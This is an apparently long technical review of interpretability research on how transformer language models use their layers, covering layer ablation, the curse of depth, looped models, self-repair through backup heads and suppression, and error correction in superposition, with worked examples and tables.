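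Layer l adds a contribution c(l) = x(l+1) − x(l) to the residual stream, and Csordás and colleagues measure its size relative to the stream, ‖c(l)‖ / ‖x(l)‖. This ratio is fairly steady in the first half of the model, drops sharply around the middle and rises again in the last few layers. The direction of the contributions changes at the same depth as the drop. For most of the first half they point partly against the stream, erasing some of its content, and in the second half they reinforce it. This reading is loose, because a layer that erases one feature and writes another shows up only as erasing.

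Next they skipped a layer s and measured how much the contribution of each later layer l changed:

change(s, l) = ‖c(l) − c′(l)‖ / ‖c(l)‖

Here c′(l) is the contribution in the run without layer s. The measure is the largest change over all tokens and prompts, so that it includes layers needed only occasionally. Skipping an early layer strongly changed the contributions of later layers, while skipping one in the second half changed them little. Yet the second-half layers affected the output probabilities about as much as the earlier ones did. The second-half layers therefore adjust the prediction largely independently of one another.

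In the clearest result, Csordás and colleagues skipped a layer only up to a certain position in the text and measured the effect only on later positions. Skipping layers in the second half of the model changed almost nothing there, except for a few layers at the very top. Later positions apparently don't reuse intermediate results from the second half, even though they can read earlier positions through attention at every layer. Logit lens results are consistent with this, as the intermediate prediction starts to converge on the final one at about the same depth.

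Csordás and colleagues studied models processing ordinary text. In a Coconut model, the second half of the layers can affect later steps through the fed-back vectors, and their experiments did not test this route.

They also asked whether harder problems use more layers. If e(l) is the effect of skipping layer l on later tokens, the depth score is

depth score = Σ l · e(l) / Σ e(l)

The score is the average layer number, weighted by each layer's effect. A four-layer model with effects of 4, 3, 2 and 1 scores 2, and one with equal effects scores 2.5. In tests with 20 examples per level, the score did not rise with difficulty on MATH, a set of competition problems, or with the number of facts to combine on MQuAKE, a set of multi-hop questions. This may be because a harder problem takes more written steps, each needing about the same depth.

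Tests on single arithmetic prompts also support this view. The researchers replaced the residual stream at one token with an average vector and recorded the layer from which this no longer affected the answer. If a model evaluated an expression one operation per group of layers, the operands of the last operation would matter until much later layers than those of the first. In Llama 3.1 8B, however, all the tokens mattered until about the same point, around the middle layers.

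Csordás and colleagues tested what extra layers add by training a linear map from each layer of Qwen 2.5 1.5B to each layer of Qwen 2.5 14B. The maps were most accurate between layers at the same relative depth. If the larger model finished the smaller model's computation and then performed additional stages, its late layers should have been hard to predict from any layer of the smaller model. Csordás and colleagues conclude that the larger model spreads the same kind of computation over more, smaller steps. But they tested only one pair of models, and the part of the larger model's activations that even the best maps fail to predict may contain something new.

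Qwen 3 32B is a partial exception. Its early layers add information without building on one another, and it starts to combine information across tokens only around layer 40. Its late layers still have little effect on later tokens. The published version of *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* extends the analysis to the OLMo 2 models.

### Why extra depth still helps

Deeper models do perform better. Across 132 models, Csordás and colleagues found that depth predicted benchmark scores even after they controlled for width. *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (2026) offers an explanation that needs no new kinds of computation. The part of the loss that depends on depth falls in proportion to 1 over the number of layers L:

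loss ≈ constant + a / L

Averaging produces the same curve. If L estimates have independent errors with variance v, their mean has variance v/L, so doubling the number of similar layers would halve this part of the loss. The paper argues that averaging is probably the cause. The matching shape is some evidence for this, but other mechanisms could produce the same curve.

Other recent measurements broadly agree that later layers mainly refine earlier results. *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025) finds that effective depth, the number of layers that contribute new computation, remains a stable fraction of total depth as models in the Qwen 2.5 family grow. *From Words to Amino Acids* (2026) similarly reports that in 26 protein models, a subset of layers does much of the useful computation and the others mainly make small refinements.

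The claim that depth use is fixed has less support. Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025), in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, found that early layers' predictions favour common words, which later layers replace with words that suit the context. When a factual answer had several tokens, the first took more layers to predict than the rest. *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (2026) found only limited evidence that pretrained models use more depth on harder relational reasoning problems. The evidence was clearer for GPT-2 and Pythia models fine-tuned on the task with few constraints, which reached plausible predictions earlier on easier problems. Depth use thus seems to depend partly on training.

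### How training could leave deep layers underused

Sun, Song and colleagues (2025), in *The Curse of Depth in Large Language Models*, blame the position of the normalisation. Most current models normalise only the input to each block, an arrangement called Pre-LN. The derivative of such a block is

I + (∂f/∂LN) · (∂LN/∂x)

where I is the identity, which passes any change in the input on unaltered, and LN is the normalisation. Normalising divides by the standard deviation σ of the stream's entries, so the second term shrinks roughly as 1/σ. Because the stream grows with depth, a block deep in the model responds less and less to changes in its input, and its derivative approaches I. The same growth weakens the training signal, since later normalisations also divide whatever the block has added by a large σ.

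For the whole model, Sun and colleagues derive a limit on how strongly the first layer's input can affect the output:

‖∂y/∂x(1)‖ ≤ Π (1 + A/σ(l) + B/σ(l)²)

The product runs over the layers, and A and B are constants. How much the deep layers can add depends on how fast σ grows. For example, if A = 1, B = 0 and σ doubles at every layer, layers 33 to 64 together raise the limit by a factor barely above 1. If σ(l) = l instead, they raise it by a factor of 65/33, or about 2. The argument that deep layers add almost nothing as a group relies on exponential growth, which is the upper end of the range that Sun and colleagues allow. But iterating the growth formula in their proof gives σ roughly proportional to depth, which leaves the deep layers some influence. The derivation also treats activations and weights as independent normal variables, which is more plausible before training than after.

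A block's derivative can also be close to the identity when its output is far from its input. For example, a block that added the same large constant vector to every input would have the identity as its derivative. Sun and colleagues therefore measure angular distance as well, and report that nearly half of the layers in Qwen3 8B lie less than 0.2 from the preceding layer. By the formula above, a distance of 0.2 is still an angle of 36 degrees.

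A controlled comparison gives the account better support. Sun and colleagues trained two models with 130 million parameters that differed only in whether normalisation came before or after each block. With normalisation before the block, deep layers resembled one another and most could be removed with little loss of performance. With normalisation after it, the early layers were expendable instead. BERT-Large, an older model that normalises after each block, showed the same reversal. The placement of normalisation influences which layers are expendable, but some layers seem to be expendable with either placement.

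Their remedy, LayerNorm Scaling, multiplies each normalised input by 1/√l to slow the growth of the residual stream. It lowered training loss in models of 130 million to 7 billion parameters. But *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?* (2025) found that it did not improve depth use on three diagnostics, and concluded that it concentrates computation in earlier layers. In *LayerRoPE* (2026), models with LayerNorm Scaling got worse beyond 96 layers, whereas ordinary Pre-LN models improved up to 256 layers and got worse at 512. The lower loss in the original experiments may therefore have a cause other than the one proposed.

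The training schedule and the number of layers also affect how well a model uses its depth. *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?* found that models that start shallow and gain layers in the middle during training made more use of their depth than models with the same normalisation trained at full depth from the start. *When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs* (2026) found that, with everything else fixed, models trained with more layers, from 12 up to 32, used each layer less effectively.

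The training data may also matter. When Csordás and colleagues trained small models from scratch on arithmetic, the models used deeper layers for later steps of a calculation, especially if they didn't have to predict the text of the question, which is unpredictable. Fine-tuning Llama 3.2 3B on arithmetic had only a marginal effect. The from-scratch results rest on manual inspection of a few examples, but they suggest that a transformer can learn to compute step by step across its layers when the training rewards it.

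### When the first hop resolves too late

Some questions seem to require steps in a fixed order. Completing "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is" takes one fact to get from the song to John Lennon and another to get from him to Yoko Ono. In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) built 82,020 of these two-hop questions. For each model, they removed the questions it could answer with part of the question missing, since that would indicate a shortcut. They then compared questions the model answered correctly with questions it got wrong despite knowing both facts separately.

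To read the states, they copied a hidden vector into a different prompt that asks for a description of what the vector represents. The table shows the average layer at which this method first decoded the bridge (John Lennon) from the end of the phrase "the performer of Imagine", and the answer (Yoko Ono) from the last word of the question. The averages include only cases where the decoding worked.

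| Model (layers) | Bridge, correct questions | Bridge, failed questions | Answer, correct questions | Answer, failed questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B (32) | 8.9 | 9.1 | 16.2 | 17.5 |
| Llama 2 13B (40) | 7.7 | 7.4 | 16.9 | 16.9 |
| Llama 3 8B (32) | 8.9 | 11.9 | 13.5 | 17.2 |
| Llama 3 70B (80) | 27.1 | 29.2 | 30.7 | 35.9 |
| Pythia 6.9B (32) | 5.4 | 4.9 | 14.1 | 13.6 |
| Pythia 12B (36) | 5.0 | 6.3 | 13.5 | 17.2 |

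In every model, the bridge appears before the answer. Each layer has its own weights, so a model that begins the second hop in layer 20 can't use knowledge stored in layer 10. If it identifies John Lennon too late, the layers that could have supplied his spouse may already have run. Biran and colleagues tested this by back-patching, which copies a state from a later layer to an earlier one at the same position and reruns the model from there. For up to 66 per cent of the failed questions, some back-patch produced the right answer.

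That figure is an upper limit, because it counts a question as repaired if any pair of a later and an earlier layer works, and a 32-layer model has 496 such pairs. The timing is also weaker evidence than the title suggests, because the bridge appears later in failed questions in only four of the six models, and in Llama 2 7B by just 0.2 layers.

Two successive hops need not contradict the finding of Csordás and colleagues that the number of hops makes no difference to how much depth a model uses, since both hops fit mostly within the first half of the model. In the correct cases, the answer first becomes readable at 38 to 51 per cent of the model's depth. In Llama 3 70B it is readable on average by layer 31, but the MLP updates that first make it the top word come around layer 68. A long stretch of refinement after the second hop would explain this gap.

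### Running the same layers again

Recurrent-depth models, also called looped models, build the second pass into their normal computation. They run one group of layers repeatedly, so every loop has access to the knowledge in those layers. *Loop, Think, & Generalize* (2026) writes the effective depth of L layers run R times as D = L × R. Geiping's group trained the best-known example, Huginn-3.5B, which has 3.5 billion parameters. *LoopCoder-v2* (2026) reports that Huginn was trained on 800 billion tokens and uses up to 50 loops.

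More loops improved Huginn's reasoning scores considerably, as Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, report. They also observed that the state converges, at a speed that depends on the context, and that it shows path independence, meaning that different starting states lead to the same result. Both observations suggest a fixed point, a state z* that another loop leaves unchanged:

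z* = f(z*; x)

*Looped Actor* (2026) adapts a design that aims for a fixed point, a state that another loop on the same input would leave unchanged, and stops looping once the state is stable. If each loop near the fixed point multiplies a disturbance by a factor c below 1, only c^k of it remains after k loops. For c = 0.5, ten loops leave about a thousandth. Noise added in an early loop could therefore almost disappear even if that loop's computation was necessary.

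A model can compute in steps and still settle to a fixed point. For example, a looped model could solve the ProsQA puzzle about Tom by marking everything one connection further from him in each loop. It would mark terpus in the first loop, brimpus in the second and lempus in the third. If no further facts follow from lempus, a fourth loop would change nothing and deleting it would be harmless, but deleting the second loop would leave the model one step short.

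*Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) describes a similar pattern in Ouro, a model with four loops. When the question was the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands, "Paris" was already the top word after one loop. For a riddle about the currency of the country shaped like a boot, the readable words in the first loop were about footwear. "Italy" appeared in the second loop, and the last two preserved it. These readings show when the intermediate step becomes visible, but not whether the answer depends on it. The paper describes convergence as mostly complete by the third loop, but Ouro's stopping mechanism assigns 49 per cent of its probability to the fourth.

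Extra loops can also lower accuracy, so not every model settles on the right answer. *Scaling to Tens of Thousands of Test-Time Iterations with Loop-Native Attention Residuals* (2026) calls this latent overthinking, in which later updates overwrite useful intermediate results. Its remedy is to combine states from earlier loops instead of relying only on the most recent one. *Looped Reasoning Finishes Earlier Than You Think* (2026) surveys several other designs that build convergence into the model, including one whose stable states correspond to solutions.

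Some tasks require a model to keep changing its state instead of settling at a fixed point. *LSTM-UT and Bounded Gated Memory for Looped Transformers* (2026) uses one such task, simulating cellular automata, which are grids of cells that a rule updates at every time step. A looped model that borrowed the residual scaling of a fixed-point design still worked up to depth 60 in every training run, as long as its training included whole sequences of updates. Techniques that stabilize loops therefore don't necessarily prevent them from computing further steps.

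## The view that computation is duplicated and repaired

Another explanation for harmless deletions is redundancy, meaning that the deleted intermediate states matter but the model has substitutes for them. Later parts of a language model often compensate for the loss of an earlier part. But recent work suggests that duplicated computation accounts for only some of this compensation, and that larger models compensate for less of the damage.

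### Two paths to the same answer

Suppose a model's answer is right if either of two separate paths, A and B, works, so that only removing both makes it wrong. If e(M) is the loss in accuracy from removing the set M, the interaction between the paths is

interaction = e(A and B) − e(A) − e(B) = 1 − 0 − 0 = 1

Removing both paths together distinguishes substitutes from unused paths, whose interaction would be 0 − 0 − 0 = 0. If the answer needed both paths, removing either one would ruin it, and the interaction would be 1 − 1 − 1 = −1.

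*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) uses a similar example to show that an explanation of a model can look complete while leaving out one of the paths. The same problem affects any experiment that removes one part at a time, such as Li and colleagues' zeroing of single latent steps or Lad and colleagues' single-layer deletions. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* points out that even a model that does well with all its latent steps removed may have used them when they were present.

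Testing pairs isn't always enough, because a third path may remain. Researchers could test all 63 combinations of six latent steps. But the smallest GPT-2 has 144 attention heads, the separate units that make up its attention blocks. These heads form 10,296 pairs, and there are far too many larger combinations to test them all.

### Residual networks as collections of paths

The residual stream creates many paths through a model. Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016), in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, expand the output of three blocks into

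y = x + f₁(x) + f₂(x + f₁(x)) + f₃(x + f₁(x) + f₂(x + f₁(x)))

At each block, information can pass through f or skip it, so n blocks create 2ⁿ paths. Deleting one block leaves half of them.

Veit and colleagues tested this on image classifiers. In a residual network with 54 blocks, deleting any single block made no noticeable difference, except that deleting one that reduces the image's resolution had a modest effect. In VGG, which has no skip connections and so only one path, deleting any layer reduced accuracy to chance. Removing 10 of the 54 blocks leaves 2⁴⁴ of the 2⁵⁴ paths, about a thousandth (the paper says a millionth), yet the error rate stayed around 20 per cent. Error rose smoothly as they deleted or reordered more blocks, even though they had not deleted any during training. They compare this to an ensemble, a group of models whose averaged prediction gets gradually worse as models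 are removed.

They also found that the effective paths are short. Most paths pass through about half of the blocks, but the training signal shrinks roughly exponentially with path length, so paths longer than about 20 blocks contribute almost nothing to it.

The network may duplicate less computation than the number of paths suggests, though. The formula splits into 2ⁿ separate terms only if the blocks are linear. Otherwise f₂ responds to the sum of its inputs, so the paths through it are not independent. Error would also rise smoothly as blocks are deleted if each block made a small, different correction. The deletions therefore show that blocks depend only loosely on one another, not that they duplicate the same computation. Lad and colleagues hypothesize that language models also behave like ensembles, and cite self-repair as support. In self-repair, however, the remaining components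 change their output when one is removed, which the members of an ordinary ensemble don't do.

### Backup heads and the Hydra effect

Wang and colleagues discovered this kind of compensation while tracing how GPT-2 completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". They measured the margin between the logits of Mary and John, the scores the model gives each name before converting scores into probabilities. Three attention heads, called name movers, attend to Mary and copy the name to the output. When they replaced these heads' outputs with averages from sentences containing three unrelated names, the margin fell by only 5 per cent, because other heads now raised Mary's logit.

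They selected the eight strongest of these as backup heads. The backups are not exact copies of the name movers. Before the damage, four resembled name movers, but two copied both names equally and another copied mainly the wrong one. The account of the circuit was incomplete even with the backups included. A targeted search found sets of heads whose removal affected the circuit and the full model very differently, by up to 87 per cent of the original margin.

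Wang and colleagues suspected that backups came from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network. But in *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found similar compensation in Chinchilla 7B, a model trained without dropout. On 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about the sport Honus Wagner played, they replaced a whole attention layer's output with its output for other prompts. In some cases a later attention layer contributed more to the answer, which they named the Hydra effect. Later MLP blocks that normally lowered the answer's logit also lowered it less. For ablations in the middle layers, the two responses together made up for about 70 per cent of the drop in the answer's logit.

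These responses can produce the same ablation result for different reasons. McGrath and colleagues illustrate this with an output y = x + f, where f comes from a later component. If f always equals −x, the output is 0 whether or not x is removed, because f cancels whatever x contributes. If f is normally 0 but supplies the missing value when x is removed, the output also stays the same, but this time because the model has a substitute for x.

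### How much repair comes from rescaling

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, extended the tests to single attention heads and ordinary training text. A head's direct effect is what its output adds to the correct word's logit without passing through later components. They define

self-repair = change in logit − change in direct effect

If a head's direct effect falls by 0.5 but the logit falls by only 0.2, the repair is 0.3. Repair occurred in several model families. It was incomplete on average, but it varied greatly from word to word and sometimes exceeded the damage.

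Some of it came from the final normalisation. Removing a head often shortens the residual stream, so the model divides the remaining contributions by a smaller number. If S and S′ are the normalisation factors before and after the ablation, and no later component changes its output,

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) · logit + (S/S′) · change in direct effect

If the logit is 15, the direct effect falls by 0.5 and the ratio S/S′ is 1.02, the logit changes by 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21. The 2 per cent change in scale repairs more than half of the damage, even though no component responds to the damage. Rushing and Nanda give a rough estimate that rescaling offsets around 30 per cent of a head's direct effect. They also describe this as 30 per cent of the repair, but the two quantities are the same only if the repair is complete.

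They give no comparable total for later components, but some individual neurons had large effects. In Llama 7B, after one head was removed, the most active repairing neuron in the last MLP block restored at least 10 per cent of the head's direct effect in over 40 per cent of cases. Many such neurons had been suppressing the correct word and suppressed it less after the removal. The repairing neurons differed from prompt to prompt.

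"Redundancy" can therefore mean simultaneous copies, backups that contribute only after damage, or rescaling. Released suppression can look like any of these if researchers check only the answer. The example below shows how removing a component A changes the margin.

| Mechanism | Margin before | Margin after removing A |
|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous copies | A adds 2, B adds 2: total 4 | B still adds 2: total 2 |
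| Backup | A adds 2, B adds 0: total 2 | B adds 2: total 2 |
| Rescaling | A adds 1, the rest adds 9: total 10 | The rest becomes 5% larger: total 9.45 |
| Released suppression | A adds 4, B subtracts 2, the rest adds 2: total 4 | B subtracts 0, the rest adds 2: total 2 |

The answer stays correct in every row. With simultaneous copies, B doesn't change, so the self-repair measure is zero even though B keeps the answer correct. With released suppression, A's direct effect is 4, but its net contribution was only 2 because B cancelled the rest. The drop of 2 accurately measures A's influence, and nothing duplicates A's computation.

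### Whether backups switch on after damage

Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) confirmed in *Conditional Co-Ablation* that joint ablation exposes the backup heads in GPT-2. Removing the three name movers changed the margin by only 0.28 from its original 2.57, but removing them together with the eight backup heads did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the individual effects. The interaction is positive, as in the example with two paths.

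To find backups without knowing them in advance, Gong and colleagues measure how much more a head matters once a set S of other heads is gone:

score = effect of removing the head when S is absent − effect of removing it when S is present

A backup head ranked above a randomly chosen other head 94 per cent of the time, compared with 67 per cent for the best method that examines only the intact model. The paper also proves that for some models, no score based on individual components of the intact model can distinguish a completely dormant backup from an irrelevant component. After the name movers were removed, freezing the selected heads at their original outputs greatly reduced the margin, so the change in those heads' outputs had been protecting the answer.

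Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that nothing switches on. They asked four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true or false, using pairs that differed in one fact. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for just over half of the effect on the verdict. Instead of deleting these neurons, Ahmad and colleagues moved their activation gradually between its values for the true and the false statement. On this scale, λ = 1 is the original value, λ = −1 is the value for the paired statement, and λ = 0 is halfway between. They then measured how much a later component r contributed to the correct verdict:

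contribution of r = own + γ · λ

Here "own" means the part that doesn't depend on the altered neurons. For 68 of 81 later components, the contribution changed roughly in a straight line, whereas the contribution of a backup that switched on only after a loss would stay flat and then rise. For 52 of these 68, γ was negative, so the component contributed more as the original signal weakened. Lines fitted at three settings predicted the results at two others with a typical error of 9 per cent of the response range. The pattern also held for seven of ten heads tested in GPT-2's name-completion circuit, all with negative γ.

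Ahmad and colleagues conclude that self-repair is the release of existing suppression, but the linear response doesn't rule out real backups. With own = 0 and γ = −2, a component subtracts 2 in the intact model and nothing at λ = 0, which is released suppression. With own = 2 and γ = −2, it contributes nothing in the intact model and adds 2 at λ = 0, which makes it a backup that responds gradually. The scores of Gong and colleagues help to separate the two cases, because removing a component that has stopped suppressing the answer should matter less than before, whereas removing a backup should matter more. Some of GPT-2's backup heads therefore probably replace lost contributions, even if they respond gradually rather than switching on.

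### Repair in larger models

Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, measured each source of repair separately on the same name-completion task:

harm = lost direct contribution − released suppression − backup response − rescaling

In GPT-2 XL, removing the ten strongest heads that retrieve the name triggered 0.97 logits of repair. The backup response contributed 0.51 logits and reduced suppression contributed 0.32, which leaves about 0.14 for rescaling.

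They then removed about 0.8 logits of direct contribution from each of six Pythia models. In separate runs, they held either selected backup heads or both these and the suppressing heads at their original outputs, so that they could not respond. Negative harm means that the margin improved.

| Pythia model | Contribution lost | Harm | Harm, backups frozen | Harm, both frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
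| 410M | 0.80 | −0.07 | 0.08 | 0.73 |
| 1B | 0.80 | −0.23 | −0.13 | 0.82 |
| 1.4B | 0.76 | −0.03 | 0.35 | 0.46 |
| 2.8B | 0.89 | 0.48 | 1.32 | 1.77 |
| 6.9B | 0.83 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.91 |
| 12B | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.88 | 1.02 |

The three smallest models repaired all of the damage, while the largest repaired about a third. In the 410-million-parameter model, most of the repair disappeared only after the suppressing heads were frozen too, so the repair came mainly from those heads suppressing less. The 12-billion-parameter model had much less suppression to release, but freezing its backups still raised the harm by 0.30.

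This evidence comes from one narrow task, but it is a reason not to assume that large models have as many substitutes as small ones. Experiments on GPT-2 and similar models may overstate how well a larger model would compensate for losing the same kind of component.

### Whether repair is an artefact of unnatural states

Ablating a head, like zeroing a latent step, can put the model in a state unlike any in its training. Rushing and Nanda suggest that some apparent repair may be a side effect of this. Measurements of rescaling support this concern. For one Pythia head, on the words where its direct effect was largest, the normalisation factor fell in every case when the head's output was zeroed and in 91 per cent of cases when it was replaced with output from other text.

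Setting a neuron to zero can be an extreme intervention, as the scale used by Ahmad and colleagues shows. Suppose a neuron's activation is 11 for a true statement and 9 for the false one. Each value lies 1 away from the midpoint of 10, but zero lies 10 away, so zeroing the neuron corresponds to λ = −10. This pushes the verdict towards "false" far harder than the false statement does, although the aim was only to remove the neuron's information.

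But their experiments also show compensation at values between those for the two real statements, where rescaling explained at most 4.5 per cent of the response they checked. This doesn't contradict the higher estimate by Rushing and Nanda, because swapping an activation for another natural value need not shorten the residual stream. Each value is natural on its own, but its combination with the rest of the model's state may still be unusual. Gong and colleagues removed other sets of three heads that caused similar damage at similar depths, and these removals did not reveal the known backups, so the response is more specific than a general reaction to unusual states would be.

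### Why training would produce backups

The ability to repair an ablation seems useless to a model that is never ablated during training. Dropout would explain this ability, because it randomly zeroes activations during training. Lad and colleagues suspect that dropout makes GPT-2 more robust than Pythia, though GPT-2's smaller layers could also be the reason. For models trained without dropout, McGrath and colleagues speculate that training itself occasionally breaks components, which would make substitutes useful.

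Backup components may also have other functions. Wang and colleagues note that training is unlikely to favour perfect copies, but that components with different roles across all text can look redundant on a narrow task. Rushing and Nanda report that backup heads copy names in some ordinary text. They propose that many components can do the same task, and that the first to do it removes the signal that would trigger the others. When they gave the backup heads the residual stream that the name movers normally read, the backups began copying names too. But some heads with basic functions, such as attending to the previous word, don't seem to have substitutes, so their proposal can't apply to every component.

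Released suppression doesn't require any preparation for damage. In the four smaller Pythia models, Gupta and colleagues found that the margin favouring the right name rises above its final value in the middle layers and then falls. They suggest that suppression develops to correct this overshoot and that repair is a by-product. The overshoot and the suppression broadly rose and fell together during training, which fits the idea but doesn't show that one causes the other.

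## The view that information is distributed and noise is corrected

Backup components can explain why a model still works after losing an attention head, but Gaussian noise disturbs every number in a state, including any copies stored there. Another explanation is that transformers tolerate noise because their own computation produces it. A model that stores more concepts than it has dimensions always works with slightly wrong values, so it may have to correct them every few layers, and the same correction would remove noise that a researcher adds. The mathematics of this idea is fairly well developed, but the evidence that trained language models work this way is much weaker.

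### Superposition and interference

A feature is a concept that the model keeps track of, such as whether the text is in French. A common assumption is that each feature has its own direction, and that the residual stream is the sum of the directions of the active features:

x = Σ f(k) · φ(k)

Here φ(k) is a vector of length 1, f(k) is 1 if feature k is active and 0 if it isn't, and the sum runs over all m features. If m is no larger than the number of dimensions d, all the directions can be at right angles to each other, in which case the dot product φ(k) · x equals f(k) exactly. In superposition m is larger than d, so some directions can't be at right angles to each other.

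With many dimensions the overlaps can be very small. The squared components of a unit vector along d perpendicular axes add up to 1, so for a random vector each averages 1/d. The dot product of two random feature directions therefore averages 0, with a variance of 1/d. Suppose that s features are active and feature j is not. Its reading should be 0, but it is actually

φ(j) · x = Σ φ(j) · φ(k)

with one term for each active feature. The terms have random signs, so they partly cancel, and their variances add up to s/d. The typical error is the square root of this:

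interference ≈ √(s/d)

Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, prove bounds of the same order.

For a model with 4,096 dimensions and 40 active features, the interference is √(40/4,096) ≈ 0.1, so inactive features read 0 ± 0.1 and active ones read 1 ± 0.1. If readings above 0.5 count as active, an inactive feature is misread only when it is off by five standard deviations, which happens about twice in ten million readings. Hänni and colleagues estimate that a network can store and compute with roughly d² features, which would be 17 million here. Only three or four of them would be wrong at any moment.

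The number 40 is only illustrative, and the result depends heavily on it. With 400 active features, the interference would be 0.31, and about 5 per cent of the inactive features would appear active.

### Why noise would build up

A layer also has to combine features and write the results back into the same crowded space. Hänni and colleagues study this with a task called Universal AND, in which a network receives m yes-or-no features and computes, for every pair, whether both are active. The obvious solution uses one neuron per pair, with the output

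ReLU(a + b − 1)

where ReLU turns negative numbers into 0. The output is 1 if a and b are both 1, and 0 otherwise. For 1,000 features this takes 499,500 neurons.

Their alternative connects each neuron to a random subset of the features, so that it responds whenever at least two of them are active. To compute whether a and b are both active, a later layer averages all the neurons connected to both. Other active features will also activate some of these neurons, but rarely many at once. This method takes far fewer neurons than there are pairs and still works when the input features are themselves in superposition, but every result contains a small error.

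Small errors can add up over many layers. If each of 32 layers added new, independent interference with a standard deviation of 0.1 and nothing removed it, the total would have a standard deviation of 0.1 · √32 ≈ 0.57. The threshold of 0.5 would then be less than one standard deviation away.

Growth could also be much faster. *Circuits in Superposition 2* analyses a network that contains many small circuits, which together have more neurons than the network itself. Active circuits leak some of their signal into inactive ones, and in the next layer this comes back as noise. Without any protection, each layer would multiply the error by about

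√(n/D)

where n is the number of circuit neurons per layer and D is the number of neurons the network really has. If n is 16 times D, the error grows fourfold per layer, so an error of 0.01 reaches 0.64 after three layers. An earlier version of this analysis had got the error growth wrong. The largest errors don't appear until the second layer, so a toy model with only one computing layer has no reason to learn to suppress them.

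### How a threshold resets the noise

A linear layer can't remove interference from all the features at once. Superposed features can span the entire space, so there is no direction left over that contains only noise. A nonlinear function can tell small readings from large ones. Hänni and colleagues use

round(z) = 3 · (ReLU(z − 1/3) − ReLU(z − 2/3))

which gives 0 for any input below 1/3 and 1 for any input above 2/3. A reading of 0.12 becomes 0, and a reading of 0.91 becomes 1.

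Their correction layer has fewer neurons than features, so it can't round each feature separately. It assigns every feature to a random set of about √(d/s) neurons, which is ten in the example above. When a feature is active, the layer adds 1 to some of these neurons and subtracts 1 from others. It then rounds every neuron to the nearest whole number from −2 to 2. The correction fails if the small errors of the features sharing a neuron add up to more than 1/3, or if three or more active features push the same neuron past 2.

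The correction brings any error small enough to round away back to the order of √(s/d). The error can't fall to zero, because the cleaned-up features still share d dimensions, but it no longer grows with depth. The correction would also remove noise that a researcher adds, as long as the noise doesn't push many readings across the threshold.

Rounding only suits features that are either on or off. If a feature can take any value, rounding 0.8 to 1 destroys information. A filter that set small readings to 0 and left large ones unchanged would remove the noise from inactive features but not from active ones. This limitation may matter a good deal if most computations in language models are closer to continuous than to yes-or-no, as one reader guessed in a comment on *Toward a mathematical framework for computation in superposition*, an earlier write-up of the same research.

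### From interference to a need for correction

The case for error correction assumes that language models store more features than they have dimensions, which is called superposition. The evidence for this is indirect and comes mainly from sparse autoencoders, networks that split activations into a large number of rarely active parts, many of which people can interpret. Hänni and colleagues say it is unclear how strongly this evidence supports superposition. They also leave open whether a significant fraction of features is rarely active. If it isn't, the interference would be too large to handle.

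The argument also depends on models computing with the superposed features directly, without first giving each its own neuron. This would save space. Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, prove that for a broad class of problems, computing m features takes at least on the order of √(m log m) neurons. For a million features, that minimum is in the thousands, ignoring constant factors. But training may not find an efficient solution. *Compressed Computation* (2025) describes a toy model of Universal AND with a dense circuit, unlike the sparse one that Hänni and colleagues constructed.

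If the errors grow from layer to layer, a deep network has to reduce them somewhere. Hänni and colleagues construct a network that alternates computing layers with correction layers, and show that it can reproduce very deep logical circuits. They write that the error could grow exponentially without the correction layers. Their construction shows that correction is sufficient but doesn't prove that it is necessary, because other designs might avoid the problem. *Block structured computation in superposition*, for example, looks for constructions with no error in the intermediate layers, but tests them only on one-layer networks.

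The proof is also about very large networks. It assumes that s is smaller than the cube root of d, which is 16 for a model with 4,096 dimensions, so it doesn't cover the example with 40 active features. The calculation of √(s/d) still applies to that example, but the proof doesn't guarantee that a correction layer will work.

If models do correct errors, they can't treat every direction alike, because they have to remove interference without removing real changes in the features. In the example, a random perturbation of length 2 changes each reading by about 2/√4,096 ≈ 0.03, which a threshold easily removes. A perturbation of the same length along one feature's direction changes that feature's reading by 2, more than enough to switch it on. The model should therefore correct perturbations along feature directions less than random ones. *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*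 credits this prediction to Hänni and colleagues and is the first to test it directly. Hänni and colleagues were more cautious, expecting a nonlinear response to small changes "along specific directions" without saying that features must be the exception.

### Activation plateaus in GPT-2

The earliest experiments tested only whether models are unusually robust around the states they normally produce. In *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, Heimersheim and Mendel (2024) took the residual stream of the smallest GPT-2 after its first layer, at the last token of ten-token text samples. They rotated this vector in random directions without changing its length, and measured the KL divergence between the original and perturbed outputs. For comparison, they did the same to artificial vectors drawn from a normal distribution.

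Rotating real activations barely changed the output until the rotation reached about 40 degrees. The artificial activations had no such flat region around them. Heimersheim and Mendel call these flat regions activation plateaus.

A threshold would produce a plateau of roughly this width in the example with 40 features and 4,096 dimensions. Rotating the state by an angle θ without changing its length leaves the noise on inactive features at about 0.1, but lowers the average reading of active features from 1 to cos θ. At 40 degrees the average is 0.77, nearly three standard deviations above the threshold of 0.5. At 50 degrees it is 0.64, and a few of the 40 features start to fall below the threshold. The match with GPT-2 may well be a coincidence, though, because the threshold was arbitrary and GPT-2 has only 768 dimensions, in which 40 active features would cause interference of 0.23.

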